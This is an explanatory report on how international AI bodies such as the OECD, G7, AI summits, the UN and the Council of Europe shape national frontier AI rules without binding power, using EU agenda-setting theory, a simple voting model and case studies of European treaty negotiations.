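# How international AI bodies influence national frontier AI rules without formal authority

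## Which international AI bodies exist, and what can they require of a government?

International AI bodies are organisations and forums in which governments, often with experts and companies, discuss artificial intelligence and agree on texts about it. With few exceptions, they cannot order a government to do anything. They publish principles, definitions, codes of conduct, technical standards and scientific assessments, and national parliaments and ministries then decide what to do with them. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, keeps a catalogue of more than 1,300 national and international AI policies. According to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a study by the Berlin think tank GPPi, the vast majority of these policies create no enforceable obligation.

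Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and those close behind them. A general-purpose model can write software, draft a contract and discuss a medical symptom, while a narrow one might only read X-rays. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) observed that only a small number of countries and large technology companies had the money and data to develop frontier models, at least through the end of 2024. Rules for frontier AI are therefore mostly rules for a few private companies, and it matters a great deal which governments have those companies in their territory.

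Formal authority is a recognised legal right to make decisions that bind others. A body has influence if it causes a decision-maker to act differently, whether or not it has formal authority. For example, a surveyor hired by a house buyer has no authority over the sale. If the surveyor reports damp in the cellar and the buyer lowers the offer by £10,000 as a result, the surveyor has had influence. If the buyer already knew about the damp and planned to offer less anyway, the surveyor had none, even though the lower offer is consistent with the report. The influence of international AI bodies is hard to establish for the same reason, since a national law can resemble an international text that had no effect on it.

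Unlike a binding text, a non-binding recommendation, which lawyers also call soft law, creates no legal duty for the states or companies it addresses. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI, uses "recommends" as its operative verb and calls the countries that sign up "Adherents". *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) describes adherence as a political commitment to make best efforts. A government that adheres and then does little may face awkward questions from other members, but it will not face a court case.

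### The main bodies

| Body | Who sits on it | What it issues | Who decides what follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 38 member governments; other countries may adhere to its AI Recommendation | Recommendations, definitions, policy data | Each adhering government |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, with the EU | Guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers | Developers, for the code; each government, for its own law |
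| AI summits | Governments, companies and researchers, with a new host each time | Declarations and voluntary company commitments | The governments and companies that sign |
| International network of government AI institutes | Public institutes that study and test advanced AI | Shared work on testing and risk | Each institute's own government |
| UN scientific panel | Experts | Scientific assessments | Governments, at the UN and at home |
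| UN Global Dialogue | All governments, with companies, academics and civil society | Discussion and exchange of practice | Each government |
| Council of Europe | 46 member states; some other states may join its AI treaty | Treaties and recommendations | Each state, by ratifying or not |
| International standards organisations (ISO and IEC) | National standards bodies and committees | Technical standards | Companies that adopt them; lawmakers and regulators who refer to them |

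Several of these bodies are recent, and some have been reorganized. In July 2024, the OECD formed a combined partnership with the Global Partnership on AI, until then a separate initiative. The partnership has had 46 member countries since February 2026, when Malta and Saudi Arabia joined, according to OECD records. Its membership is wider than the OECD's and includes Brazil and India.

The summits have no standing membership. RPC's *Part 4* (2026), a law firm's overview of AI regulation worldwide, traces them from the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023 through Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025 to India in February 2026, with Geneva to follow in 2027. Sixty countries signed the Paris statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom broke no rule by declining. Ninety-two countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration in India. The network of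 institutes grew out of the first summit, and ten countries and the EU committed in Seoul to cooperate more closely.

The UN has two even newer bodies, a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 to assess how AI is changing people's lives, and the UN scheduled the release of its preliminary report for 1 July 2026. The UN describes the Global Dialogue, which has co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia, as the place where every country can take part. RPC lists the Dialogue's first session for 6–7 July 2026 in Geneva and its second for May 2027 in New York.

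Unlike the other bodies, the international standards organisations ISO and IEC publish texts that read like engineering or management manuals. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. A company can adopt such a standard without government involvement, and the standard becomes a legal matter only if a legislature, a regulator or a contract makes it one.

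People disagree about whether having so many overlapping bodies is a weakness. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have both called for a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Kerry and colleagues think it is too early to consolidate, arguing that many linked forums can adapt faster than a single one and that the others can carry on if one fails. Even if they are right about speed and resilience, the forums would still have no power to require anything of an unwilling government.

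### Why "supranational" fits only in part

A supranational body is an organisation above the state whose staff or members can act with some independence of any one government. An intergovernmental body is an organisation or forum in which governments themselves take the decisions. Writers on AI policy often call both kinds supranational. Golpayegani and colleagues, for example, define supranational bodies broadly as entities that represent the interests of several countries. The narrower definition is more helpful for working out who has power over whom.

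By that test, most of the bodies in the table are intergovernmental, with supranational elements of varying size. The OECD Recommendation shows how the two mix. More than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 to work out principles. An OECD committee turned these into a draft, which it approved in March 2019, and the OECD Council, where member governments sit, adopted the text in May. Experts with no government mandate could therefore shape the wording, but it needed governments' approval to become an OECD text. The UN panel is more independent, since its members are scientists and other specialists rather than delegates, but governments voted to create it and its output is advice. ISO and IEC fit neither category well because their members are national standards bodies, many of them private.

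The European Union is the clear example of a supranational body. The European Commission, whose members may not take instructions from national governments, proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. It is a regulation, a form of EU law that needs no further national legislation to take effect. Golpayegani and colleagues explain that a regulation binds member governments and everyone who operates in the EU's single market, including private companies. The AI Act also applies to developers outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output.

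The EU has full formal authority to bind its 27 member states and the companies that sell there, and no body in the table has anything like it. The EU has no such authority over the laws of the United States, Japan or Britain, so if their lawmakers borrow from the AI Act, they do so through influence rather than obligation.

### A treaty that binds those who ratify it

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU and with a much wider membership, produced the first international treaty on AI meant to be legally binding. This framework convention aims to keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the Council of Europe, all 46 member states took part in the drafting, along with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada and Japan. China did not take part. The convention opened for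 signature on 5 September 2024.

A state that signs a treaty expresses support for it and, under the general law of treaties, must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, as Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, points out. The state becomes a party, with the full set of duties, only when it ratifies the treaty, usually after approval at home.

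The Council of Europe's AI convention is not in force in December 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and can take effect no sooner than three months after the fifth. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* entry listed 21 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, but only one ratification. The EU had ratified on 15 May 2026 at a ministers' meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). Because the EU is not a member state, its ratification counts towards the five but not towards the three. Even if four more ratifications arrived in December, the convention could not take effect before 1 April 2027.

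Portfolio, drawing on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, suggests some reasons for the slow ratification. Parliamentary approval and legal checks take time. Governments may also be wary because entry into force would start regular meetings where the parties interpret the treaty and monitor how each country applies it, while rivals might not have accepted similar duties. Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mainly as a signal. These explanations are plausible, though it is hard to know how much each one matters to any particular government.

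The one ratification is also weaker evidence of the treaty's power than it may appear, because existing EU law already largely met the duty the EU accepted. The Commission had proposed the AI Act before negotiations on the treaty began in 2022, and the EU declared on ratifying that it would apply the treaty's principles to private companies through that Act.

A state that ratified the treaty would have to have measures on transparency, accountability and the protection of human rights (Council of Europe, 2024). It would also have to give an independent body the powers and resources to oversee compliance, and report to the other parties within two years. But the treaty usually requires each party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so existing law may be enough, and parties carry out the common principles in a manner appropriate to their own legal systems.

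The convention leaves governments the most choice over frontier AI. It applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. A party must also address the risks from other private companies, but it can do so either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it can change its choice at any time. Norway has declared that it will apply the principles directly, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

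The convention also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Some of the risks that worry governments about frontier models could arise inside a company before release, yet a government could comply with the convention without having a specific rule on how a developer tests its strongest unreleased model.

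The parties' meetings, formally the Conference of the Parties, would not be able to order states to close such gaps either. The conference may discuss problems, make recommendations on interpretation and help settle disputes amicably, but it cannot fine a state or strike down a law. GPPi expects the exemptions for the private sector and national security to weaken the treaty's effect, but also finds that the compromises made it accessible to more countries and easier to adapt to new technology. Both judgements seem right, since the features that make the treaty easier to join also reduce what joining requires.

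### Agenda, options and decision

If almost no international body can require a government to regulate frontier AI, any effect most of them have must come some other way. Following a law from its beginning helps show how.

Ministers first have to believe that the problem deserves their time. Severe risks from frontier models compete with housing, tax and everything else a government could legislate on. A scientific assessment or a summit might move a risk up the agenda, meaning the list of problems that decision-makers take up, or get it there sooner.

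Once a government has taken up the problem, officials need something to propose. They might license developers before training begins, order outside audits or require reports of serious incidents. They might instead make each developer publish a safety framework, which explains how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Officials in a hurry may well use wording that already exists. The OECD reports, for instance, that the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the UN all use its definition of an AI system.

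The next stage is the decision, the vote or signature that turns one option into a rule. Outside the EU, and without a ratified treaty, national authorities make this decision (or state legislatures, in a federal country such as the United States). An international body can still influence it by leading a government to adopt a rule it would otherwise have rejected. But this effect is the hardest to demonstrate, because the government usually had its own reasons for adopting the rule.

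Influencing one stage of national rulemaking doesn't guarantee influence over the next. A summit could persuade twenty governments to worry about the same risk, but they might then pass different laws or none. An international body could also supply a definition for a law that parliament was already going to pass, which would affect the law's wording but not the decision to regulate.

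## How does multi-level governance theory separate setting the agenda from taking the decision?

The distinction between shaping a law and enacting it owes much to research on American politics. Political scientists later applied it to the European Union, where the Commission drafts most laws and other institutions vote on them. Multi-level governance, a theory that grew out of research on the EU, holds that supranational, national and subnational actors make policy together and that no single level controls the whole process. The EU has far more formal authority than the OECD or an AI summit, but the theory is still useful for judging those bodies because anyone who applies it has to ask who had power at each step in the life of a law.

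### From regional funds to a theory

In 1988 the European Community, the EU's forerunner, doubled its regional funds and required national governments to run the funded programmes in partnership with regional authorities and the Commission. Regional authorities could now deal with officials in Brussels as well as with their own national governments.

The political scientist Gary Marks examined the results in a 1993 chapter on the Community's regional policy. According to *Twenty years of multi-level governance* (Stephenson, 2013), Marks asked who had shaped the new institutions and what kind of political order was emerging from them. He also urged researchers to look beyond treaties, major laws and financial decisions, where national governments plainly dominated. This was sound advice, since a researcher who studies only treaties will mostly see governments at work. But studying regional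 spending creates the opposite bias, because it is one of the areas where regions are most likely to have influence.

Marks described "a system of continuous negotiation among nested governments at several territorial tiers". He thought some functions of the central state had moved up to the supranational level and others down to regions and localities. Trein, in *Multi-level Governance*, traces the concept to this passage. Critics soon complained that it was only a concept, because it described how the EU was arranged without explaining what caused the arrangement or predicting what would come next. Stephenson finds the complaint a little unfair, since few rival frameworks predict much either. Still, a description that fits every outcome can't show whether a supranational body has influence. The next version of the theory was easier to test.

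### Two models and how to tell them apart

*European Integration from the 1980s* (Marks, Hooghe and Blank, 1996) contrasts two models of the EU that lead to different predictions. In the state-centric model, national executives (ministers and the officials who work for them) control the EU, and its institutions act as their agents. In the multi-level model, national executives remain powerful but share control with actors above and below them.

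| What to look at | State-centric prediction | Multi-level prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The EU's institutions | Governments together impose their preferences on the Commission, the European Parliament and the Court of Justice | Governments share decisions with these institutions |
| A single government | It keeps its sovereignty in relation to the other governments | It cannot be sure of getting what it wants from their joint decisions |
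| Regions and other subnational interests | National governments control their access to EU politics | They act directly at EU level, or use the EU to put pressure on their own governments |

Marks and his co-authors favoured the multi-level model. They argued that collective decision-making and supranational institutions had diluted the sovereignty of individual states, and that states were losing control over how domestic interests reach international politics.

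Majority voting supports the prediction about single governments, because a government that loses a vote is bound by a law it opposed. According to E-International Relations' *Explaining European Integration*, the 1996 article also argues that some joint decisions, such as those that harmonise national rules, create winners and losers, so they can't simply be the least that every government would have accepted.

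The evidence on regions is harder to interpret. Hundreds of them were opening offices in Brussels in this period, which seems to support the multi-level model, but Stephenson also reports an objection from the political scientist Ian Bache, who thought the theory failed to distinguish governing from merely taking part in a dialogue. An office in Brussels shows that a region wants influence but doesn't show that it has any, and the same is true of a seat on an international AI panel. Trein adds that some researchers see multi-level arrangements as strengthening governments at the expense of parliaments. If they are right, a national executive may give up some control in Brussels and gain some at home.

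### Who holds what at each stage

The 1996 article also divided policy-making into initiation, decision, implementation and adjudication. The EU's attempt to ban tobacco advertising, a case study in Princen and Rhinard's *Crashing and Creeping*, shows how power can pass from one actor to another between these stages.

At the initiation stage, somebody identifies a problem and drafts a proposal. For most EU legislation, only the Commission may make the formal proposal, though the idea often comes from elsewhere. In the case of smoking, the heads of government called for action on cancer in 1985, and the Europe against Cancer programme followed. The Commission and a group of sympathetic experts then worked out specific measures. Because the Commission had very little legal authority over health, they presented tobacco rules as a way to keep the EU's internal market working. The Commission put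 forward a first draft of the advertising ban in 1989.

At the decision stage, the proposal went to the Council of Ministers, where national governments vote, and to the European Parliament. The tobacco industry lobbied against the ban and Germany opposed it, but the Council approved it by qualified majority, which requires more than half the votes but not unanimity. The Parliament took part under the co-decision procedure. Pollack (1999), in *Delegation, Agency and Agenda Setting in the Treaty of Amsterdam*, found that the 1997 treaty effectively made the Parliament an equal partner of the Council wherever this procedure applied.

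Even in the EU, national governments do most of the work of implementing laws, though regional authorities share it in regional policy. *The Powers of the Union* (Franchino, 2007) used data from five decades to argue that most EU laws depend heavily on national administrations, leave them ample discretion and tightly limit the Commission's involvement. A government that has lost a vote may therefore regain some of what it wanted by applying the law loosely or late.

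Adjudication means settling disputes about what the law requires and whether it is valid, and in the EU the Court of Justice makes the final decision. Germany challenged the advertising ban there, and the Court annulled it in 2000 because it could not see how a complete ban on advertising would help the internal market, the legal basis the Commission had chosen. The EU adopted a weaker version in 2003.

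Germany had lost at the decision stage and won at the adjudication stage, while the Commission started the process and ended up with less than it had proposed. This outcome is hard to reconcile with the idea that either national governments or the Commission controls everything. Although a single case can't show how often such things happen, in this one, presenting a health measure as a market measure at the initiation stage helped the proposal pass at the decision stage but caused it to fail at adjudication.

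Cloutier's *New issues new actors EU commercial policy making* explains why researchers can disagree so sharply about who runs the EU. Accounts that stress state power focus on the decision stage and treat agenda-setting as a task governments have delegated to the Commission. A researcher who starts from the Council's votes is almost bound to find governments in charge.

Outside the EU, national institutions control the decision, implementation and adjudication of a frontier AI law. An international AI body therefore has its best chance to influence the law at the initiation stage, although a regulator might also use the body's guidance or technical standards when implementing it.

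### Two types of multi-level governance

*Types of Multi-Level Governance* (Hooghe and Marks, 2001) distinguishes two ways of spreading authority across levels. Type I resembles a federation, with a small number of general-purpose governments, each with its own territory, arranged in a few lasting tiers. A town lies within one region, and the region within one country. Type II consists of many special-purpose bodies whose territories overlap and which come and go as needs change. For example, the Swiss canton of Zurich had 178 associations of local communes in 1994, set up for particular services such as hospitals and rubbish collection.

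Hooghe and Marks found Type II governance widespread where national and international politics meet. They pointed to more than 150 international environmental treaties, most of which address one problem, such as whaling or the shipment of hazardous waste. The EU combines both types.

AI bodies look much more like Type II. Their memberships overlap, most of them have narrow tasks, and governments rearrange them easily, as they did when they integrated the Global Partnership on AI with the OECD. But the resemblance is mostly structural. Some of the Swiss associations can raise taxes, which no AI summit can do.

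Trein notes that scholars disagree about whether the theory applies outside the EU. Its claim that states have lost control depends on institutions that AI bodies lack, such as majority voting and a supranational court. It therefore seems safest to borrow only the theory's division of policy-making into stages, which doesn't require those institutions and applies to any law.

### Formal agenda-setting depends on two rules

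Pollack noticed that researchers used "agenda-setting" for two activities. Formal agenda-setting is the procedural right to make a proposal that is easier to adopt than to amend. Informal agenda-setting is the use of expertise, framing and brokering to shape which problems and solutions decision-makers consider.

Governments have a practical reason to let only one actor make proposals. If every member could make them, those who lost a vote could immediately demand another, and voting might never end. A single proposer prevents this but also gains power over the result.

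An agenda setter's power depends on how many votes it takes to adopt a proposal (the voting rule) and how many it takes to change it (the amendment rule). Pollack showed this by comparing two EU procedures in which the Commission had the same right to propose.

Under the consultation procedure, as Pollack described it, the Council needed unanimity both to amend a Commission proposal and to adopt it. This made the proposal hard to change, but it also let any one government block it. The Commission therefore had to satisfy the least willing government, and Pollack rated the Commission's formal agenda-setting power as minimal or non-existent. The European Parliament had even less, since the Council had to ask for its opinion but could ignore it.

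The Single European Act of 1986 introduced the cooperation procedure, which let the Council adopt a proposal by qualified majority but still required unanimity to amend it. The Commission could now choose the version it liked best among those that a qualified majority would prefer to having no law. A government that wanted to soften the text needed every other government to agree, including those that were happy with it. The Parliament also gained some power, but only through the Commission. If the Commission accepted a parliamentary amendment, it became part of the proposal and was just as hard for the Council to remove.

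Governments knew that these rules mattered. During the negotiations for the 1997 treaty, several of them suggested letting member states make their own proposals, or letting a qualified majority amend the Commission's. Smaller states in particular resisted because they saw the Commission's exclusive right to make proposals as protection against domination by large states, and the changes failed. The cooperation procedure no longer exists. Most major EU laws, including the AI Act, now pass through a later form of co-decision, in which the Council and the Parliament must both approve the text.

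A body with the exclusive right to propose can also choose to propose nothing. Häge (2011) stresses that being able to keep an issue off the agenda matters at least as much as influence over issues already under debate. If only the Commission may propose a law on some subject and it chooses not to, governments that want the law cannot vote on it.

AI bodies outside the EU have no formal agenda-setting power over national legislatures. The OECD, the G7 and the UN can't introduce a bill in the US Congress or the Japanese Diet. A minister or legislator has to turn a recommendation into a bill and introduce it, and colleagues can then amend it like any other bill. International bodies also can't keep frontier AI off a parliament's agenda by staying silent about it. A treaty comes closest to an exception, since a parliament usually has to accept or reject the text as a whole. But the national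 government decides whether and when to submit the treaty, as the single ratification of the Council of Europe's AI convention illustrates.

### Policy entrepreneurs and policy windows

A body without formal power has to rely on persuasion. Pollack took his account of informal agenda-setting from the political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 work was about policy-making in the United States. Kingdon started from the premise that policymakers often lack information. They may not know which problems are serious or which solutions would work, and sometimes they are unsure what they want.

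A policy entrepreneur is a person or organisation that uses this uncertainty to offer a definition of the problem and an acceptable solution. According to Kingdon, a successful one is known for expertise or leadership, has political connections or a reputation for negotiating skill, and is persistent. Persistence matters because the proposal has to be ready when a policy window opens, which is a period when decision-makers are willing to act on the problem. An entrepreneur usually can't open the window and may have to wait years for it.

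Pollack thought the preparations for the Single European Act came close to the ideal case. Jacques Delors, the president of the Commission, would have preferred to pursue monetary union. He and his colleague Lord Cockfield chose instead to promote the completion of the internal market, because every government might agree to it. They presented it as a single package with 1992 as its target date, won the support of multinational companies and gave the treaty conference of 1985 detailed proposals to work from. The Commission had no formal agenda-setting power at that conference, where governments had to agree unanimously and could put forward any text they liked. Its proposals became the basis for negotiation all the same. (Whether governments would have reached a similar deal without the Commission is part of a long dispute about how real such influence is.)

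At the conference that began in 1996, the Commission, the Parliament and the Court again had no formal power, but this time the governments were well informed. Pollack concluded that the three institutions had very limited influence on the outcome. In his view, informal agenda-setting is strongest when the future is uncertain, governments have unclear preferences and the supranational body knows more than they do.

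Princen and Rhinard distinguish two routes by which issues reach the EU agenda. In the route "from above", political leaders react to a striking event, while in the route "from below", specialists slowly build up proposals. The advertising ban came mostly from below, whereas EU action on bioterrorism came from above. After the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, EU leaders meeting in Ghent called for stronger European measures, and lower-level officials then supplied competing proposals. Leaders can overcome inertia quickly, but they may turn to other issues before anyone has settled the details. Specialists produce usable details but risk losing control of a proposal once a wider group takes it up. An AI summit seems closer to the route from above and an OECD expert group to the route from below.

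By Pollack's criteria, international bodies have mixed prospects in frontier AI. Uncertainty about the technology is high, which should make governments more open to outside advice. But developers usually know the most about their own models, and a government that tests those models or has their developers in its territory may know more than an international secretariat. In that case, the international body lacks the information advantage that Pollack thought an entrepreneur needed.

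### Five states and one proposal

To see the effect of these rules, suppose five states are considering how strictly to regulate frontier AI, on a scale from 0 (no rules) to 10. Their ideal levels are 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. Each state's loss is the distance between its ideal and the rule in force, so the state at 4 loses 3 points under a rule of 7. Frontier AI is currently unregulated, and an international body with the right to propose wants a rule of 9.

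Suppose first that a majority can adopt the proposal and that amending it is very hard. The states have to choose between 9 and 0. The states at 2 and 4 vote no because they are closer to 0. The other three vote yes, including the state at 5, which is four points from 9 and five from 0. The rule of 9 passes by three votes to two, although only one state wanted a rule that strict. The Commission had this kind of power under the cooperation procedure.

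If adoption requires unanimity, the state at 2 has a veto. It loses 2 points with no rules and 2 points with a rule at 4, so it will reject anything above 4. The strictest rule that can pass is therefore 4 (assuming that a state votes yes when it is indifferent), and a sensible proposer that wants 9 will ask for 4. Its proposal then passes without amendment, and an observer who counted successful proposals might conclude that the proposer was powerful. *European Commission's Agenda-setting Influence*, in the European studies journal JCMS, raises the same puzzle about the real Commission, namely how much of its influence is its own if it has to tailor proposals to what others will accept.

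If a majority can amend the proposal freely, the result is 5, the middle state's position, even though the proposer wants 9. The states at 2, 4 and 5 would vote for 5 over anything stricter, and the states at 5, 7 and 9 would vote for it over anything weaker.

Without the common vote, the body can only recommend. Each state enacts its own ideal, so the five laws are at 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. The state at 9 follows the recommendation exactly, but it would have passed the same law if the body had never existed.

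A recommendation can have more effect if states lose something by ignoring it. Suppose the body recommends a minimum of 6, and a state that stays below it loses an extra 3 points. The loss might come from embarrassment in a peer review, where other states assess its laws against the agreed text, or from investors who avoid countries with weak rules. The state at 5 would lose only 1 point by moving to 6, so it moves. The state at 4 also moves, because it would lose 2 points by moving and 3 by staying. The state at 2 would lose 4 points by moving, so it keeps its own rule and accepts the loss of 3.

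| Arrangement | State at 2 | State at 4 | State at 5 | State at 7 | State at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority adopts, amendment is hard | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Adoption needs unanimity | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Majority can amend freely | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Recommendation, no cost for ignoring it | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Recommended minimum of 6, cost of 3 for staying below | 2 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 9 |

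A more ambitious recommendation would not necessarily achieve more. If states still lost 3 points by ignoring the recommendation, a minimum of 9 would move only the state at 7, which would lose 2 points by complying. The states at 4 and 5 would lose 5 and 4 points by complying, so they would return to their own ideals.

The other way to change a state's law is to change what its government believes. Suppose a scientific assessment convinces the state with an ideal of 2 that frontier models are more dangerous than it had thought, and its ideal rises to 4. It would then enact a rule of 4 even without a penalty for doing less. With the recommended minimum of 6 and the penalty of 3 also in place, it would enact a rule of 6, like the other state with an ideal of 4. Writing about a reform of German regional policy, Conzelmann (1998), in *‘Europeanisation’ of Regional Development Policies*, similarly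 suggested that European policies that laid down no rules could still matter by changing the preferences of national policymakers.

A government's choice also depends on what it expects other states to do. It might want a rule of 6 but enact 4 because it expects its neighbours to stay lax and attract its companies. If a joint recommendation persuades it that the neighbours will also tighten their rules, it may enact a stricter one without learning anything new about AI. Rules can also become easier or harder to enact. A ready-made definition, for instance, can save officials months of drafting.

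In this model, each government picks the law that it expects to leave it with the smallest loss. A recommendation can therefore change a government's choice only by changing what it believes or what it would lose under each option. A body with formal agenda-setting power can get a different result without persuading anyone, as it did when the state at 5 voted for 9 while still preferring 5.

Counting the laws that match a recommendation would overstate the body's influence. With a minimum of 6 and a cost of 3, four of the five states end up with laws that meet the recommendation, but the states at 7 and 9 would have met it anyway.

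## Do bodies without formal powers change outcomes, or do states get what they already wanted?

Researchers on European integration long assumed that supranational officials could steer governments by persuasion alone. In *A New Statecraft?* (1999), Moravcsik argued that nobody had tested this assumption properly. National governments employed millions of people and had long experience of negotiating with one another, while the European Commission had about 15,000 staff, few of them technical specialists. He therefore questioned why governments would need the Commission to supply them with information or ideas.

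Moravcsik also objected to how other researchers chose their cases. They tended to pick a negotiation that had succeeded, find an energetic official involved in it, and credit the official with the success. His reply to the political scientist Oran Young, *Theory and Method in the Study of International Negotiation* (1999), compared such officials to the oxygen in a fire. A fire needs oxygen, but oxygen is nearly always present, so it doesn't explain why one building burned and another didn't.

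Moravcsik argues that international officials can influence governments informally only under two conditions. Governments must be so short of information or ideas that they would otherwise miss an agreement that benefits them all, and the officials must have better access than governments to what is missing. If either condition fails, he expects the officials' efforts to be redundant, because a government would have done the same work, or futile, because governments don't want the result.

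### Five treaty negotiations

Moravcsik tested whether supranational officials changed the outcomes of what he considered the five most important negotiations in the European Community's history. They had no vote in these negotiations and no special right to make proposals, so any effect they had must have been informal. For each negotiation, he examined who made the proposals, brokered compromises and built support at home, and whether governments were already doing these jobs themselves.

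The first case was the Treaty of Rome, which six governments negotiated between 1955 and 1957. The main proposals for the common market, the core of the treaty, came from German and Dutch politicians. Historians often credit the treaty to Jean Monnet, the first head of the earlier European Coal and Steel Community, but he wanted an atomic energy organisation and privately urged national leaders to drop the common market.

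The European Commission did not get the common agricultural policy it wanted in the 1960s, though drafting many of the founding texts made it look powerful. It wanted low support prices and fairly open trade, but governments adopted high prices and protection from imports. The Commission kept its place in the talks by reversing its position. In 1965 its president, Walter Hallstein, tried to tie the farm agreement to central financing, but the attempt failed after France boycotted the Community's meetings for six months.

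German chancellor Helmut Schmidt and French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing launched the European Monetary System of 1979 and negotiated it through personal representatives. Roy Jenkins, then president of the European Commission, had made speeches in favour of monetary integration. He later estimated his contribution to the Franco-German proposals at less than 25%, which Moravcsik thinks is still too high. The one idea unique to Jenkins, large transfers from richer to poorer countries, received no serious consideration.

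Jacques Delors seems to have affected only a few secondary matters in the Maastricht Treaty of 1991, such as financing for poorer countries, even though he chaired the committee that drew up the plan for monetary union. When Moravcsik interviewed members of the committee, including Delors, none could recall a significant proposal that Delors had made or vetoed. During the treaty negotiations, governments settled nearly all the disputed monetary questions in Germany's favour, often against Delors.

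Moravcsik allows one exception, the Single European Act of the mid-1980s. It was the only one of the five cases in which governments had not already made detailed proposals close to the final agreement. The Commission's plan for the internal market combined nearly 300 measures, on subjects from customs forms to industrial standards. Most of the ideas were old, and one official recalled that they came from "the desk drawers of Commission officials". But no national ministry had both the knowledge and the incentive to combine them, and the multinational companies that stood to gain were poorly organised. The Commission and groups in the European Parliament helped with both problems.

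Even here, Moravcsik calls the influence of supranational officials secondary. They probably made the agreement broader and quicker, but they didn't shift its benefits towards their own preferences. In the 1998 working paper that preceded the article, Moravcsik argued that supranational officials have power if and only if they help domestic groups or government departments overcome their failures to organise.

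The study is persuasive about Monnet and Jenkins, since governments were plainly doing the work that admirers credited to the two men. But its standard is demanding. Pollack says it requires a proposal to be both unique and successful, so an official who revives an idea governments have neglected might get no credit. All five negotiations also ended in agreement, though Moravcsik replies that each included many failed proposals, which gives him some variation to work with.

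It is also unclear how far the findings apply outside Europe. The Community's officials had more staff and prestige than most international secretariats, so if they rarely had informal influence, weaker bodies should have even less. But a dozen or so wealthy democracies with decades of shared experience may need less help than nearly 200 governments with very different capacities. Moravcsik acknowledges both points.

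### What happened at Amsterdam

The negotiations over the Treaty of Amsterdam gave supranational bodies another chance to influence a treaty, and by then they had learned from Maastricht. According to Pollack, the Commission, the Parliament and the Court of Justice all submitted reports in 1995 on how the existing treaty was working. The Commission and the Parliament also sat on the group that prepared the agenda. Britain and France then insisted on keeping the Parliament out of the conference, but the Commission took part at every level.

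All three bodies avoided grand federal schemes. The Commission tried to ask for as much as it thought governments might accept, and its formal opinion of February 1996 resembled the final treaty in what it said about employment, social policy and several other subjects. Pollack doubts that the opinion caused the resemblance. He thinks it more likely that the opinion reflected governments' views, because the Commission had anticipated what they would accept.

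Governments had known for years that the conference was coming and had a good idea of what they wanted. They rejected some of the Commission's main aims, including its requests on majority voting and trade in services. When they did act on subjects the Commission had raised, the provisions were often much weaker than it had proposed. The Parliament gained a good deal of power from the treaty, but Pollack attributes this mainly to governments' concern for democratic legitimacy rather than to the Parliament's lobbying.

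Pollack accepts that the Commission may have had influence behind the scenes. A senior Commission official told him that it had helped defend its exclusive right to propose laws and helped shape the provisions on employment and asylum. Pollack wanted more interviews, including with national governments, before accepting this account. That was sensible, since officials have a reason to remember their own work as important.

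Pollack also warns against concluding from such conferences that supranational bodies don't matter. Treaty negotiations are unusual events in which governments have a "home-team advantage", while in everyday EU law-making the Commission and Parliament have formal powers. This is a fair defence of the EU's institutions, but the OECD and AI summits have no such powers, so the treaty conferences are the closer comparison for them.

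### The Commission's formal rights and its results

Later research suggests that formal rights don't guarantee influence either. Oztas and Kreppel (2022), in *Power or Luck?*, compared the Commission's annual work programmes with the priorities of other EU institutions. In a summary for JCMS, they report that nearly 60% of the Commission's priority initiatives became law between 2000 and 2014. An initiative was more than 30% less likely to succeed when the other institutions had not announced the same priority, and less likely still when the Commission tried to take the EU into a new policy area.

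The Commission's influence looks smaller when measured as a share of all new laws. Kreppel found in *The Limitations of the Inside Track* that only 40% of the legislation the EU adopted over a decade came directly from the Commission's stated priorities. This is compatible with the earlier percentage, which is a share of those priorities. *Leading the Band or Just Playing the Tune?*, which covers 2000 to 2011, explains the gap by distinguishing a technical agenda-setter, which drafts the proposals, from a political one, which gets its own preferences into law.

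Almost 40% of the Commission's successful initiatives had no explicit match among the other institutions' priorities, so these figures don't show that it is powerless. Some scholars think the European Council, where heads of government meet, has displaced the Commission as the main agenda-setter, but Bocquillon and Kassim argue in *Setting the EU's agenda in time of crises* that this view misunderstands how the two institutions work together. Still, if a body with an exclusive right to make proposals does much better when others already share its priorities, a body that can only recommend probably depends even more on such agreement.

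Evidence from UN agencies gives more support to the view that international officials can change outcomes. *Under what conditions does bureaucracy matter* (Ege, Bauer and colleagues, 2022) examined 17 decisions in four agencies, covering food, health, labour and education. It counted a secretariat as influential only if the decision would have been different without the secretariat's actions. All four secretariats could be influential in favourable circumstances. Even a secretariat with little independence could have influence when a subject was both technically complex and politically contested.

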